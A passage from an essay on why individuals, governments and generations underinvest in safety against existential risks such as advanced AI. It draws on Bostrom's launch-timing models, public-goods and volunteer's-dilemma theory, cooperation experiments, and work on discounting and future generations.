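Both models assume that everyone who survives shares in the gains. Bostrom says that citizens of the leading country might benefit more than others, but leaves such questions aside. How the gains are distributed matters greatly to a selfish person. Suppose that one person in ten gets 1,400 years and the rest still have 40. Average life expectancy would be 176 years, so a risk of up to 77% would be acceptable on the existing-people view. But nine people in ten would gain no extra years, so as far as lifespan goes, each of them would have a selfish reason to refuse any risk.

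The limit is also 77% if everyone would share equally but there is only a one-in-ten chance that superintelligence extends life. The possible gain of 1,400 years is so large that even strong doubts about it make little difference. But this holds only if a year of life in the thirtieth century counts as much as next year. At a 3% discount rate, a one-in-ten chance of the gain justifies a risk of only about 7%.

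The gain in lifespan is uncertain. Bostrom calls 1,400 years conservative, since superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections. But nobody has yet stopped human ageing, and he notes, when discussing AI systems short of superintelligence, that new treatments need long clinical trials and then more time to reach most of the world. Medicine might also lengthen life without superintelligence, in which case people would lose less by waiting. Bostrom says it might make sense to wait 50 years if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years.

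In both models, the worst possible outcome is also that everyone dies. A lasting dystopia of the kind Ord describes could be worse than death for the people living in it, so including that possibility would lower the acceptable risk.

### Children, consent and later generations

In his blog post *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström complains that Bostrom's paper considers how long and how well people live but hardly what they want. If you asked an average person what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe she would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, he writes, she would be more likely to question your sanity than to answer 95%, or even 1%.

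Bostrom discusses a grandmother who would gain from an early launch but may prefer a later one for her grandchildren's sake. Her grandchildren may want an earlier launch for her sake, so he thinks that concern for family might roughly cancel out. This is a fair answer for living relatives, but not for the wish that humanity should survive or for concern about grandchildren who aren't yet born, because nobody has an opposite wish to balance these.

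Even a modest wish of this kind changes the result. In Bostrom's first timing model, the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year. Someone willing to give up a tenth of her life expectancy for humanity's survival could wait almost eleven years instead of eight months, and the risk at launch would be about 6% instead of 19%. Jones observes that calculations from the individual's standpoint treat a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of a tenth of the population. Many people think extinction is worse, and his model leaves that out.

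Häggström also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent, and thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone launches a superintelligence. A defender could answer that people who will die during a delay haven't consented to the delay either. The two cases differ somewhat, though, because deciding not to launch leaves them with the risks they already face, while a launch exposes billions to a new one.

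He also complains that the restriction to existing people gives Bostrom deniability, since Bostrom can publish a case for speed and then say he was only working out what one view implies. Bostrom does state the restriction in his subtitle and again before his first model. Working out what a view implies without endorsing it is reasonable, and it is necessary for predicting what self-interested people will do. But the comparison with surgery is easier to remember than the restriction, and policymakers could easily adopt the comparison and ignore the restriction.

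The case for an early launch mostly fails for someone who counts future generations. Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they reduced existential risk, since a delay would lose a small part of humanity's future, while extinction would destroy all of it. Jones found an apparent exception. With γ at 2 and infinite consumption, putting more weight on the future lowered the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%. But if AI also halved mortality, the added weight raised it from 30.4% to 91.2%, because every later generation would live longer too. This result assumes that AI must be launched now or never. If people can launch a safer system in 50 years, later generations still get their longer lives, and only those who die in the meantime lose out.

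### Refusing delay and refusing to pay

The case for an early launch gives a selfish person a reason to refuse delay, but it also gives her more reason to fund safety work that causes no delay. If a successful launch would bring her 1,400 years of life, cutting its risk by one percentage point adds 14 years to her life expectancy. Removing a 1% chance of death from an ordinary remaining life of 40 years adds less than five months. (With discounting at 3%, the gap is much narrower, about four months against two.) Someone who expects AI to give her a very long life should therefore want more spent on making it safe than someone who expects little from it. If she still contributes nothing, something other than the case for an early launch must explain it.

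## Why each person leaves the work to others

Suppose a country of 340 million people could buy a safety programme for $34 billion, or $100 each, that would cut everyone's risk of death by 1 in 10,000. If the value of a statistical life is $10 million, that cut is worth $1,000 to each person. If everyone paid, each person would get a benefit worth ten times what they paid.

Suppose a citizen is deciding whether to send in her $100. If the risk falls in proportion to spending, her money buys one 340-millionth of the total reduction. It lowers her own risk of death by about 3 in 10 trillion, which is worth $0.000003 to her. The same $100 is worth $1,000 to the country as a whole, but practically all of that benefit goes to other people. Her choice doesn't depend on what the others do, because if they all pay, she gets her $1,000 of safety anyway, and if none of them do, her $100 buys her almost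 nothing.

She might still pay out of concern for the others. Since her $100 brings them $1,000, she should pay if she values a stranger's dollar at more than about 10 cents of her own. That is a lot to ask, because by the same rule she should give $100 whenever it would bring strangers $1,000. If the programme protected all eight billion people equally well, the threshold would drop below half a cent, but only for someone whose concern grows in proportion to the number of people helped, and most people's doesn't.

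By contrast, a government acting for all 340 million people compares a cost of $34 billion with a benefit of $340 billion, and should pay even if no other country helps. If the same programme would protect a neighbouring country of 3.4 million people, that country's government would compare $34 billion with $3.4 billion and refuse to pay alone, although its citizens value their lives just as highly. A country would need 34 million people to break even by paying alone.

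The assumption that risk falls in proportion to spending could be wrong in two ways. First, early spending might achieve more than later spending. But a selfish person would need each dollar she gave to cut her own risk by at least 1 in 10 million, which is 34 million times the effect of the programme's average dollar. Second, the programme might achieve nothing until it has the full $34 billion. Her $100 would then be worth $1,000 to her if it completed the sum and nothing otherwise, so she should pay if she thinks the chance that her $100 will complete it is better than one in ten. When millions of people decide separately, the chance is far lower.

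### Larger groups and displaced gifts

Olson concluded that a larger group falls further short of the best supply of a collective good and is less likely to obtain even a minimal amount (quoted in Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo, 2017, *Let Me, or Let George?*). His reasons were that in a larger group each member gets a smaller share of what her own effort produces, it is less likely that any member gains enough to pay for the whole good, and organising people costs more. He called a group "privileged" if at least one member would gain by providing the good alone. In the $34 billion example, the world's states are a privileged group because any state with more than 34 million people gains by paying, but the citizens of a single state are not.

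Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986), in *On the private provision of public goods*, modelled voluntary giving by people who divide their income between their own consumption and a common fund, and who care only about what they consume and how large the fund is. Other people's gifts then work like extra income. When someone else gives another dollar, a giver can cut her own gift by most of that dollar and still keep the fund nearly as large as she wanted.

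Suppose everyone earns $60,000 and wants the fund to equal a tenth of the sum of her own income and the others' gifts. One person would give $6,000. Two people would give $3,158 each, or $6,316 together. With 340 million people, the fund would reach only about $6,667, because others cut their gifts by almost as much as each new person gives. If they could all make a binding agreement, each would choose to give $6,000, and the fund would be about $2 trillion.

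This supports only half of Olson's conclusion. The larger group falls much further short of what would be best for it, but it ends up with slightly more than a small group does, not less. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* reaches a similar result for identical people who share the risk that a system will fail. As their number grows, their total effort stays the same while the best amount of effort rises.

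Displacement also affects public spending. Andreoni and Kanbur (2007), in *Twenty surprising years of BBV*, list among the model's surprises that when a government taxes givers a fixed sum to pay for the same good, they cut their gifts by the full amount of the tax and the total doesn't change. This can happen only if they were already giving at least that much. Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020), in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, state that shifting income between people likewise leaves the total unchanged only if everyone affected is a giver and remains one. A citizen who gives nothing to the $34 billion programme has no gift to cut when the state taxes her $100, so nearly all of the tax is additional money. Displacement is a more serious worry with large donors. A foundation that spends $50 million a year on safety research may well spend less once a government starts to fund the same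 work.

The model is less convincing as a description of why people give. Faias and colleagues cite Andreoni's result that, with enough potential givers, only the richest person gives anything. Real charities have many donors of ordinary means, so people presumably care about more than the size of the fund.

### When one volunteer is enough

Some safety work needs only one person's effort. An engineer who notices that a laboratory's air filter has failed can protect everybody by reporting it, and a second report adds nothing. Diekmann (1985) modelled such situations in *Volunteer's Dilemma*.

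Suppose that n people each gain b if at least one of them acts, and that acting costs c, which is less than b. Someone who acts gets b − c for certain. Someone who abstains gets b unless all the others abstain too. If each person abstains with probability q, the chance that all n − 1 others abstain is q^(n−1). When everyone behaves alike, acting and abstaining must be equally attractive, since otherwise all would act or none would, and in either case each would do better to switch. So

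b − c = b × (1 − q^(n−1))

which gives

q = (c/b)^(1/(n−1))

The chance that nobody acts is q^n, or (c/b)^(n/(n−1)). The following results assume that a person who acts gives up a tenth of what the action brings each person (c/b = 0.1).

| Number of people | Chance that a given person abstains | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 1% |
| 10 | 77.4% | 7.7% |
| 1,000 | 99.8% | 10.0% |

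As the number of potential helpers grows, it becomes less likely that anyone helps, which is the other half of Olson's conclusion. But the chance that no one helps never rises much above 10%, however large the group. Selfish people do far better here than in the $34 billion example because the person who acts receives the whole benefit b herself, rather than a 340-millionth of it.

Large states are in the same position as these volunteers. The $34 billion programme would cost a state of 340 million people a tenth of what it is worth to that state. If there were ten such states, and each decided without knowing what the others would do, the formula gives a 7.7% chance that none of them would pay. In practice they could talk, which might help them agree on one payer or might only prolong the argument about who it should be. The dilemma disappears if everyone already expects a particular party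 to act. For example, an engineer whose job is to inspect the filters can't assume that somebody else will report the fault.

### Published research and careful deployment

How much harm free riding does also depends on how people's efforts combine. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, distinguished three cases, which Varian illustrates with a city's defences. Total effort matters if the city has one wall whose strength depends on the sum of the builders' work. The weakest effort matters if attackers will come over the wall at its lowest point. The best effort matters if the city has several walls and only the highest counts.

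The outcome of the $34 billion programme depends on total effort. In Varian's model of such cases, the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work and everyone else free rides. The same happens when only the best effort counts. When the weakest effort counts, nobody can free ride in the ordinary sense, because a builder who leaves his stretch of wall low lets the enemy in on himself as well, and nobody gains by building higher than the lowest stretch. Any number of identical people can therefore reach the best level of care out of pure self-interest, but they can also get stuck at a lower level if each expects the others to be careless. Hirshleifer concluded that people undersupply a public good least when the weakest effort counts, and most when the best effort does. He thought this explained why disasters bring out so much unselfish behaviour, since a community's survival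 may then depend on each person doing his duty.

The value of published safety research depends largely on the best effort any one developer makes. Once one laboratory has found a reliable way to detect that an AI system is deceiving its users, the others can copy it, and a second, worse method adds little. Each developer therefore has a reason to hope that a rival will do the research. Where many small findings build on one another, total effort matters more. The safety of deployment depends on the weakest effort if one badly controlled system could cause a catastrophe, because the other developers' care can't make up for one developer's recklessness.

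Deployment may be a more serious problem than Hirshleifer's ranking suggests, because Varian's favourable result assumes that everyone has the same costs and benefits. Where these differ, the level of care depends on the party with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost, and adding parties makes the system less reliable. If each developer has an independent 5% chance of being reckless, the chance that at least one is reckless is 23% among five developers and 64% among twenty. A developer's ratio might be low because caution would cost it a large profit, or because its managers think the danger is negligible. Once a selfish developer expects another to be careless, it has little reason to remain careful itself, which is one way that competition between companies can lower standards.

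The distinction between research and deployment also helps with the dispute over whether existential risk is a tragedy of the commons. Protection from extinction is a public good, so paying for safety research is more like paying for a lighthouse than like sparing a shared pasture. Risky behaviour is more like overgrazing the pasture. If a society will tolerate a total risk of catastrophe of 1% per decade, a company whose product adds 0.4 percentage points leaves less room for everyone else's risks, much as an extra cow leaves less grass. This matters in practice because limits can curb risky behaviour but don't fund safety research.

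Someone who prevents a catastrophe also protects herself, but for most people the chance of success is too small for this to matter. Suppose a researcher's career has a one-in-a-million chance of preventing human extinction. With eight billion people alive, she would save 8,000 lives on average. At $10 million a life, that chance is worth $80 billion to everyone alive but only $10 to her, so an altruist has an excellent reason to take up the career and an egoist has almost none.

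A more important difference is that herders can all see the grass disappearing, whereas people disagree about whether some existential risks are real. This makes them less likely to agree on penalties for those who add to the risks. The disagreement also depends partly on self-interest, because anyone who profits from a dangerous activity has a motive to doubt that it is dangerous.

### What people do in experiments

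In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested the three cases on people who chose their contributions in turn. As the theory predicts, they found the least free riding when only the weakest contribution counted and the most when only the best one did. But they began by noting that people free ride far less than traditional theory implies.

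In the usual experiment, each member of a small group receives some money and decides how much to put into a common pot, which the experimenter enlarges and divides equally among them. In a well-known version by the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter, four players each received 20 tokens per round, and each token in the pot paid every player 0.4 tokens. Contributing one token therefore brought the group 1.6 tokens but returned only 0.4 to the giver, so a selfish player would give nothing. In such experiments, people typically start by giving about half their money, then give less and less as the rounds go on.

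One explanation for the decline is that selfish players gradually learn which choices earn them the most. Another is that many people are willing to give as long as others do, and cut back when they see others giving less. The second explanation implies that free riding depends partly on trust, and that people who could see others contributing would contribute more themselves. John Ledyard was cautious about such explanations in his survey, *Public Goods: A Survey of Experimental Research*, writing that the many factors affect one another in unknown ways and that "Nothing is known for sure."

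Punishment greatly increases contributions. When Fehr and Gächter let players pay to reduce the earnings of others after seeing what each had given, contributions stopped declining, and in groups that stayed together they rose close to the maximum. Irwin likewise concluded in *Implications for climate-change policy of research on cooperation in social dilemmas* that cooperation improves when cooperators can punish defectors without having to stop cooperating themselves, and when people have timely information about who is cooperating. Neither condition holds among 340 million strangers, who can't see which of them sent in $100. Purely selfish people also wouldn't pay to punish strangers, since the rest of the group would get most of the benefit, so these results depend on some players not being purely selfish.

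Experiments on the volunteer's dilemma also contradict the pessimistic theory. Kopányi-Peuker (2018), in *Yes, I'll do it*, had 648 people in Amsterdam and Valencia play the game once. Everybody in a group received €10 if anyone volunteered, and volunteering cost €5 or €8. For a group of 103 and a cost of €5, the formula predicts that fewer than 1% will volunteer and that there is an even chance that nobody will, but 21% volunteered. Every group of 15 or more had at least one volunteer, while a third of the groups of three had none at the same cost. She had only one group of about 100 at each cost, but Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, also found that larger groups were less likely to end up without a volunteer, even though each member was less likely to volunteer.

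Whether people leave work to others also seems to depend on its purpose. Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter (2025), in *Willingness to volunteer among remote workers is insensitive to the team size*, hired people online to check user comments for hate speech. After a first paid round, everyone in a team would get a bonus of €0.90 if at least one member checked another 30 comments. Between 51% and 55% of workers volunteered, whether the team had 3, 30 or 300 members. When the researchers told workers in a further experiment that the extra work had no importance beyond the bonus, team size did affect volunteering. This is encouraging for existential safety, where few people could doubt that the work has a purpose, although the volunteers gave up only a few minutes, a far smaller sacrifice than a career.

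Bergstrom and colleagues tried to find out how many people want to be the one who helps. In each group, all but one member received $10, and any of them could volunteer to give up a small sum so that the remaining member would get most of $10 too. The first volunteer paid. The researchers classed people who volunteered immediately, without waiting to see whether someone else would, as "let-me-do-it" types. These people made up 22% of participants when helping cost $1 and was anonymous, and 36% when the experimenters announced who had paid. When helping cost $4, the figures fell to 15% and 19%. Around two-fifths of people wouldn't pay $4 even when nobody else could help.

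Bergstrom and colleagues conclude that people who like to help can overcome free riding unless the task needs widespread participation. This plausibly describes safety research, where a few dedicated people may achieve a great deal, but there is less hope for the $34 billion programme, which needs widespread participation. If a fifth of the population sent in $100 each, they would raise $6.8 billion. That is far more than selfish people would give, but it would leave four-fifths of the programme unfunded.

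### A shared catastrophe

Most of these experiments offer people a gain, but Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008) threatened them with a loss in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*. Groups of six started with €40 each, and in each of ten rounds every player could put €0, €2 or €4 into a fund. If the fund reached €120, or €20 per player, players kept whatever they hadn't contributed. If it fell short, they lost all their remaining money with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the version of the game. Of the ten groups that played each version, five reached the target when the risk was 90%, one when it was 50%, and none when it was 10%. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, which repeated the 90% version, describes the original result in much the same way.

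Not all of these failures are evidence of free riding. Players who share the cost equally keep €20 each. If nobody contributes, each keeps an average of €4 when the risk is 90%, €20 when it is 50%, and €36 when it is 10%. At 10%, then, a selfish group would do better on average by not contributing, even if it could act as one. At 50%, it gains nothing on average by paying. Only in the 90% version did people fail to buy protection that was clearly worth its price. Most of the groups that failed there had come close to the target, so they paid nearly the full cost and probably still lost the money they had left.

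Those failures occurred even though the incentives favored contributing more strongly than in the $34 billion example. If the other five players are going to contribute €100 between them, a selfish sixth player should add the last €20, since she then keeps €20 for certain instead of having a 10% chance of keeping €40. But each player may hold back early, hoping the others will make up the difference, and the group can then run out of rounds.

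*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* reports experiments in which fear of crossing a known threshold made cooperation almost certain. Players still cooperated when they were unsure how bad the consequences would be, but cooperation collapsed when they were unsure where the threshold was. If nobody knows how much is enough, no contribution is clearly decisive, and each slightly improves the odds for everybody, as in the $34 billion example. Advanced AI appears to be such a case, since nobody knows how much safety work would be enough.

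*Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports that groups also did better when members could tell one another how they felt about the game and how they expected it to go. Communication kept cooperative players contributing when the group had fallen behind, but it made no difference to free riders.

### Whether an egoist can defend the outcome

If all 340 million people follow rational egoism and nobody pays, each is $900 worse off than if everyone had paid. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit called a theory "directly collectively self-defeating" when each person would achieve the aims it gives her less well if everyone successfully followed it than if nobody did. Rational egoism is self-defeating in this sense whenever selfish people face a problem like funding the $34 billion programme.

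Parfit didn't think this refuted rational egoism. The theory is about what each person has most reason to do, and it doesn't give people a common aim. Each citizen did better by keeping her $100, whatever the rest did. The $900 loss came from what all of them did together, and none of them could have avoided it alone. The result would count against egoism only if egoism were a code for groups to adopt.

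Parfit thought this kind of collective failure was a stronger objection to common-sense morality than to egoism as a theory of individual rationality. Under common-sense morality, we should give priority to our own children, friends and compatriots, but in some situations everyone's children do worse if every parent does this. Parfit argued that because morality is meant for people to follow together, it fails here on its own terms and needs revising. His argument also applies to conscientious governments. Suppose a hundred countries of 3.4 million people each could share the $34 billion programme, with each paying $340 million and gaining $3.4 billion. If every government refuses to contribute because its first duty is to its own taxpayers, all of them fail their taxpayers. An official who appeals to duty therefore has a weaker defence than an egoist who admits to caring only about herself.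 Ethical egoism has a similar problem, unless its defenders deny that morality has to work for people collectively.

The philosopher David Gauthier, in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), denied that rational egoists must end up in this position. He argued that a person does better if she is disposed to keep bargains with others who share that disposition, because they will then be willing to cooperate with her. He thought that if it is rational to acquire the disposition, it is also rational to act on it. Parfit had already given a reason to doubt this last step. A man facing an armed robber might benefit from a drug that makes him temporarily insane, since threats would no longer work on him. Taking the drug would be rational, but what he did under its influence would still be irrational. Gauthier's argument also requires people to be reasonably good at telling who will cooperate, which the two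 owners of Hume's meadow might manage but 340 million strangers could not.

An egoist doesn't have to defend the outcome, though. She can consistently keep her $100 and support a law that makes everyone pay, including her, because the law would leave her $900 better off. But campaigning and voting for the law are also contributions to a public good. If her vote had a one-in-ten-million chance of deciding the matter, it would be worth less than a hundredth of a cent to her. That is too little to justify walking to the polling station, although she should vote for the law if she is there anyway.

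## Why benefits that come later carry little weight

The citizen who keeps her $100 would keep it even if the safety it could buy arrived immediately. Delay gives her another reason to keep it, because people usually give a benefit less weight the later it comes. Economists call this *discounting*. At a discount rate of 1% a year, $100 in thirty years is worth about $74 today (100/1.01³⁰), and at 5% it is worth about $23.

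An egoist may have good reasons to discount her own future. She might be dead in thirty years, and an extra dollar will matter less to her if she is richer by then. Both reasons are consistent with rational egoism, which rules out only caring less about a good merely because it comes later. But they justify a discount rate of only a few per cent a year, and people in experiments seem far less patient. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) cites a meta-analysis that puts the average adult's rate at about 33% a year, compared with around 5% in models of whole economies. At 33%, $100 in thirty years is worth about two cents today. The estimates vary enormously with the setting, however, and nobody who applied such a high rate consistently would save for old age.

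A single discount rate also leaves out *present bias*, the extra weight people put on whatever happens now. Suppose someone halves the value of everything that isn't immediate. She refuses to pay $100 today for safety worth $150 next year, because she counts that safety as $75. But she will promise to pay $100 next year for $150 of safety the year after, because she compares $50 with $75. When next year comes, she refuses to pay, which is the wavering Hume noticed.

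At a 5% discount rate, a benefit ten years away keeps 61% of its value, so ordinary discounting can't explain why people neglect a danger that may strike soon. The effect is much larger over centuries, and it is stranger when the benefits are lives. Leigh pointed out in the Australian Treasury lecture that a 5% rate makes one life today worth more than eight billion lives in 500 years. Even at 1%, one life today would be worth about 145 lives then. Economists can defend discounting later people's money by arguing that those people will probably be richer, but being richer wouldn't make death a smaller loss to them.

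### Generations that cannot bargain

Unlike a man who neglects his own old age, a generation that neglects the future leaves other people to suffer, and they can't reward or punish anyone for it. In *A Perfect Moral Storm*, an article about climate change, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner (2006) called the starkest version of this the "pure intergenerational problem". He imagined generations that never meet, each of which can enjoy something that harms its successors. Almost every generation would rather all of them held back than none did, but each does better by not holding back, whatever the others do.

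Suppose that a generation loses 10 units by holding back and spares the next generation a loss of 30. If every generation holds back, each loses 10, whereas if none does, each generation after the first loses 30. All but the first would therefore be 20 better off if every generation held back. But by the time a generation chooses, its predecessors have already made their choices, so it would lose 10 by holding back and gain nothing.

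This problem is worse than the one in Hume's meadow, where the owners could sign a contract or refuse to help a neighbour who shirked last year. *Why we need future generations* sets out the resulting worry that living people can free ride on later ones without risk of sanction. The first generation, which for a new technology is the people now alive, also has no selfish reason to want an agreement, because nobody before it could have harmed it.

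Real generations overlap, however, and the philosopher Joseph Heath notes that models produce a policy of investing nothing for one's successors only if their generations don't overlap. If young workers will support the old only when the old have looked after what they inherited, even a selfish middle-aged person has a reason to look after it. This incentive may work for pensions and forests, but it works poorly for extinction. If a gamble that risks extinction fails, nobody is left to withhold a pension, and if it succeeds, the young inherit a rich world and have little reason to complain.

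Because generations overlap, it is also misleading to contrast "us" with "future generations". Crooked Timber's *"Future generations" are already here* (2012) objects that a policy which discounts later wellbeing must also give less weight to young people alive today. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the wellbeing of a daughter born when her mother was 25 counts for less than half as much as her mother's did at the same age. A toddler today may well live past 2100, so a catastrophe many decades from now could harm people who are already alive.

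In *Reflecting on A Perfect Moral Storm* (2014), Gardiner answered critics of his use of game theory by stressing that climate change combines several distinct problems, including one between countries. He didn't claim that the pure problem describes the world completely.

### Testing a risky technology

Gardiner's generations know that they are doing harm, but people often don't know whether a new technology is dangerous until someone uses it. Pitsuwan's *Intergenerational Experimentation and Catastrophic Risk* (2022) models generations that live for two periods and choose, when young, whether to use such a technology. The young get the benefit, but a catastrophe harms everyone alive. Each period of use without a catastrophe makes people more confident that the technology is safe. If a catastrophe happens, everyone learns that the technology is dangerous and stops using it.

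Suppose the benefit is 0.2 and the harm to each person from a catastrophe is 1. Suppose also that, if the technology is dangerous, each period of use has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe. A generation that thought only about its youth would use the technology as long as it put the probability of danger below 40%, because at 40% the expected harm (40% × 50% × 1) equals the benefit of 0.2.

But a generation will be old when the next one chooses, so its limit depends on what it expects the next one to do. If its successors will use the technology only after seeing a safe trial, holding back protects it in old age, and it should be more cautious. If they will use it anyway, it might as well take the benefit first, and a catastrophe now would also prevent them from causing one later. Either expectation can sustain itself from one generation to the next.

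If a period lasts thirty years and people discount at 1% a year, Pitsuwan's formulas put the limit between 29% and 64%. The limit that serves all the generations best is 38%, so they may test the technology too little or too much. A cautious generation gives up knowledge that would have been useful for centuries, because its members won't be alive to use it. At a discount rate of 5%, the possible limits run from 36% to 45% and the best is 22%, so the generations always take too much risk.

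These results assume that the damage is temporary. If it is permanent, the argument for getting in first no longer holds, because people who cause a catastrophe in their youth also live with it in old age. At 1% a year, the limit is then between 19% and 29%. But the best limit falls further, to 12%, because the damage reaches every later generation. Pitsuwan's formulas imply that selfish generations always accept too much permanent risk, whatever the benefit, the danger or the discount rate. This model therefore doesn't support the worry about too little testing when the danger is extinction.

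Pitsuwan also found that giving the old some say, but less than half, can correct excessive risk-taking when the damage is temporary and people discount heavily. This works because the old people in his model gain nothing from the technology. If AI could extend their lives, giving them more say might instead increase risk-taking.

### The risks that later generations take

Even a generation that cares about its successors may not be able to do much for them, because they can fail to preserve the safety it leaves. Thorstad (2023) argues in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that longtermists often overlook this. Suppose every later century carries the same risk of extinction, r. If humanity survives this century, it can expect to last 1/r centuries, counting this one, so cutting this century's risk by one percentage point adds 0.01/r centuries to humanity's expected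 survival.

| Risk in each later century | Expected gain from a cut of one percentage point now |
|---|---|
| 20% | 5 years |
| 1% | 100 years |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years |

Many longtermists put this century's risk at 15% to 20%. If later centuries are as dangerous, preventing a catastrophe now does little for the distant future. The benefit can be enormous only if the risk soon falls by several orders of magnitude and stays low, an assumption known as the "time of perils" hypothesis. But no generation can ensure that later ones will be careful, and each will be tempted to leave the sacrifice to the next. Thorstad calculates that if this generation runs a one-in-ten risk and humanity is aiming for an average of one in a million, 100,000 later generations would have to run no risk to make up for it.

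The number of people yet to come may also be smaller than it seems. Thorstad cites projections that, if women settle at an average of 1.66 children each, at most 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. Bostrom's "conservative" figure is 10¹⁶. Future people would outnumber the living by about three to one on the first estimate and about a million to one on Bostrom's. Projections of birth rates over centuries and projections of interstellar settlement are both shaky.

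All this weakens the ambitious claim that people spend far less on safety than they owe to future generations. It hardly affects the modest claim about people alive today, because a woman who avoids dying in a catastrophe in 2035 gains the rest of her life whether or not her descendants destroy themselves in 2300.

### How danger makes people impatient

Growiec and Prettner identify a further difficulty that does affect the living. They argue that the more likely people think extinction is, the less reason they have to invest in avoiding it. In their model, a selfish person who has a yearly chance m of dying from ordinary causes and a yearly chance M of dying along with everybody else multiplies the value of a benefit, for each year of delay, by

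(1 − m) × (1 − M)

If m is 1%, a benefit thirty years away keeps 74% of its value when M is zero and 55% when M is 1%. People discount later benefits according to the risk they believe in, not the actual risk.

A selfish person doesn't care whether she dies in an extinction or from another cause, but a parent does. Someone who cares about her descendants as much as herself, in a population of constant size, can ignore m, the yearly risk of ordinary death, because children replace the people who die. Nobody replaces them after an extinction, so she still discounts later benefits by a factor of 1 − M per year, where M is the yearly risk of extinction. When M rises from zero to 1%, the weight she gives to a benefit in thirty years falls from 100% to 74%, so altruism towards one's family doesn't cancel the effect of extinction risk.

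The conclusion seems to contradict Jones's spending model, in which a higher risk justifies more spending. But people in Jones's model can pay to reduce the risk, whereas the model behind the paradox treats M as fixed and calculates only how much later consumption is worth.

The two results are consistent because one concerns risk that spending can remove and the other concerns risk that it can't. Someone with 40 years left on average gains 0.4 years of life expectancy if a one-off 1% risk of death is removed, and 0.8 years if the risk is 2%, so prevention is worth twice as much when the removable risk doubles. If a separate, unavoidable danger doubles her yearly chance of dying, she has only 20 years left on average. Removing the original 1% risk then adds only 0.2 years, so prevention is worth half as much because she has less life left to save.

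Growiec and Prettner allow for this, but they call it the "only exception", which applies when people believe that a particular measure will lower the risk. That is a large exception, since nobody would pay for a safety measure they thought useless. The paradox does explain how fatalism can reinforce itself. A campaigner who persuades people that extinction is likely, but not that anything would help, gives them a reason to enjoy themselves while they can. One danger can also weaken the case for dealing with another. If people believe that AI brings a 1% yearly risk of extinction, a climate measure that pays off in fifty years loses about 40% of its value to them.

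### Experiments with later beneficiaries

In *Intra- and intergenerational discounting in the climate game* (2013), Jacquet, Hagel and colleagues adapted Milinski's game, in which a group must reach a target of €120 to avoid a probable loss. Players in successful groups received cash the next day in one version and seven weeks later in another. In a third, the experimenters spent the money on planting oak trees, which would absorb carbon for decades, mostly to the benefit of other people.

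The seven-week delay reduced cooperation less than the switch to oak trees did. All 11 groups in the oak-tree version failed, though many players invested at first, according to the press release *Delayed gratification hurts climate change cooperation* (2013). Edge's *Delayed Gratification Hurts Climate Change Cooperation* reports that the best group raised €116. It also notes that the players were anonymous and couldn't reward or punish one another, which probably made them less cooperative.

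Both titles are misleading, because the players in the oak-tree version would get no gratification later, so a selfish player had no reason to contribute anything. The trees changed who benefited as well as when, so the experiment can't show how much of the failure came from the delay. In another experiment, researchers varied the delay and the recipient separately. They gave people $7 and told them that whatever they left for the next participant would grow by half. People left less when that participant would come six months later instead of the same day, and also when the participant was more socially distant.

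Jochem Marotzke, one of Jacquet's co-authors, concluded in *People don't put a high value on climate protection* (2013) that those who make the effort also need a short-term material benefit, for example from exporting clean technology. That seems right for climate change, but protection from a catastrophe that could happen this decade already includes such a benefit, since it protects the people who make the effort.

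Hauser, Rand and colleagues (2014) obtained more hopeful results in *Cooperating with the future*. Five players shared a pool of 100 units, and each could take up to 20. If they took no more than 50 in total, the pool refilled for another group of five. If they took more, all later groups got nothing. After each group, there was an 80% chance that another would follow. Nobody could gain by leaving anything, so selfish players would have emptied the pool.

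Although 68% of the players took their fair share of 10 units or less, the pools still collapsed. Of the 18 pools due to pass to a second generation, only 4 survived the first, and none lasted to the fourth. In most groups, a minority used up the pool by taking far more than their share.

Hauser and colleagues then let each group vote, and gave every player the median number of units that the group had voted for. All 20 pools survived in every generation. Voting still largely worked when later groups were less likely to exist or when saving the pool required a larger sacrifice. It was much less effective when it bound only three of the five players. In simulations based on the players' decisions, 84% of pools lasted 15 generations when the vote bound all five players, compared with 1.5% when it bound three.

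On the Oxford Uehiro Centre's blog, the researchers left open whether voting had made people feel more responsible for the future or had given confidence to those who already did. Most of the improvement could have come without either effect, because voting lets the majority overrule the rest. If each player has a 68% chance of being willing to take only a fair share, all five are willing in 15% of groups, but at least three are willing in 81%. The share of willing players also rose to 88% under voting, which raises the chance of a majority to 99%.

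The experiment differs considerably from existential risk, because the successors were a single small group that came next and everybody knew exactly how much they could take without depleting the pool. But it suggests that what looks like indifference to later generations can be a failure of cooperation within the present one, since a majority cared enough to make a sacrifice and a few people were able to make it pointless.

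### The stake that living people have in posterity

Parents want their children to outlive them, and many people care about grandchildren they haven't met. For the next eighty years or so, this concern may motivate many of the sacrifices that bargaining can't secure. It motivates less sacrifice for more distant descendants, partly because affection fades and partly because more people share the responsibility. A great-great-grandchild has sixteen great-great-grandparents, most of whom have never heard of one another. Each can leave the child's safety to the other fifteen, so concern for one's own descendants gradually becomes concern for a public good.

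People also want to leave something behind. Lisa Zaval and colleagues (2015), in *How Will I Be Remembered?*, found that people gave more to an environmental charity after writing about how they hoped later generations would remember them. People can want to be remembered by later generations without caring about their welfare. This motive may lead donors to fund a hospital that bears their name rather than help prevent a catastrophe, since few people remember who prevented one.

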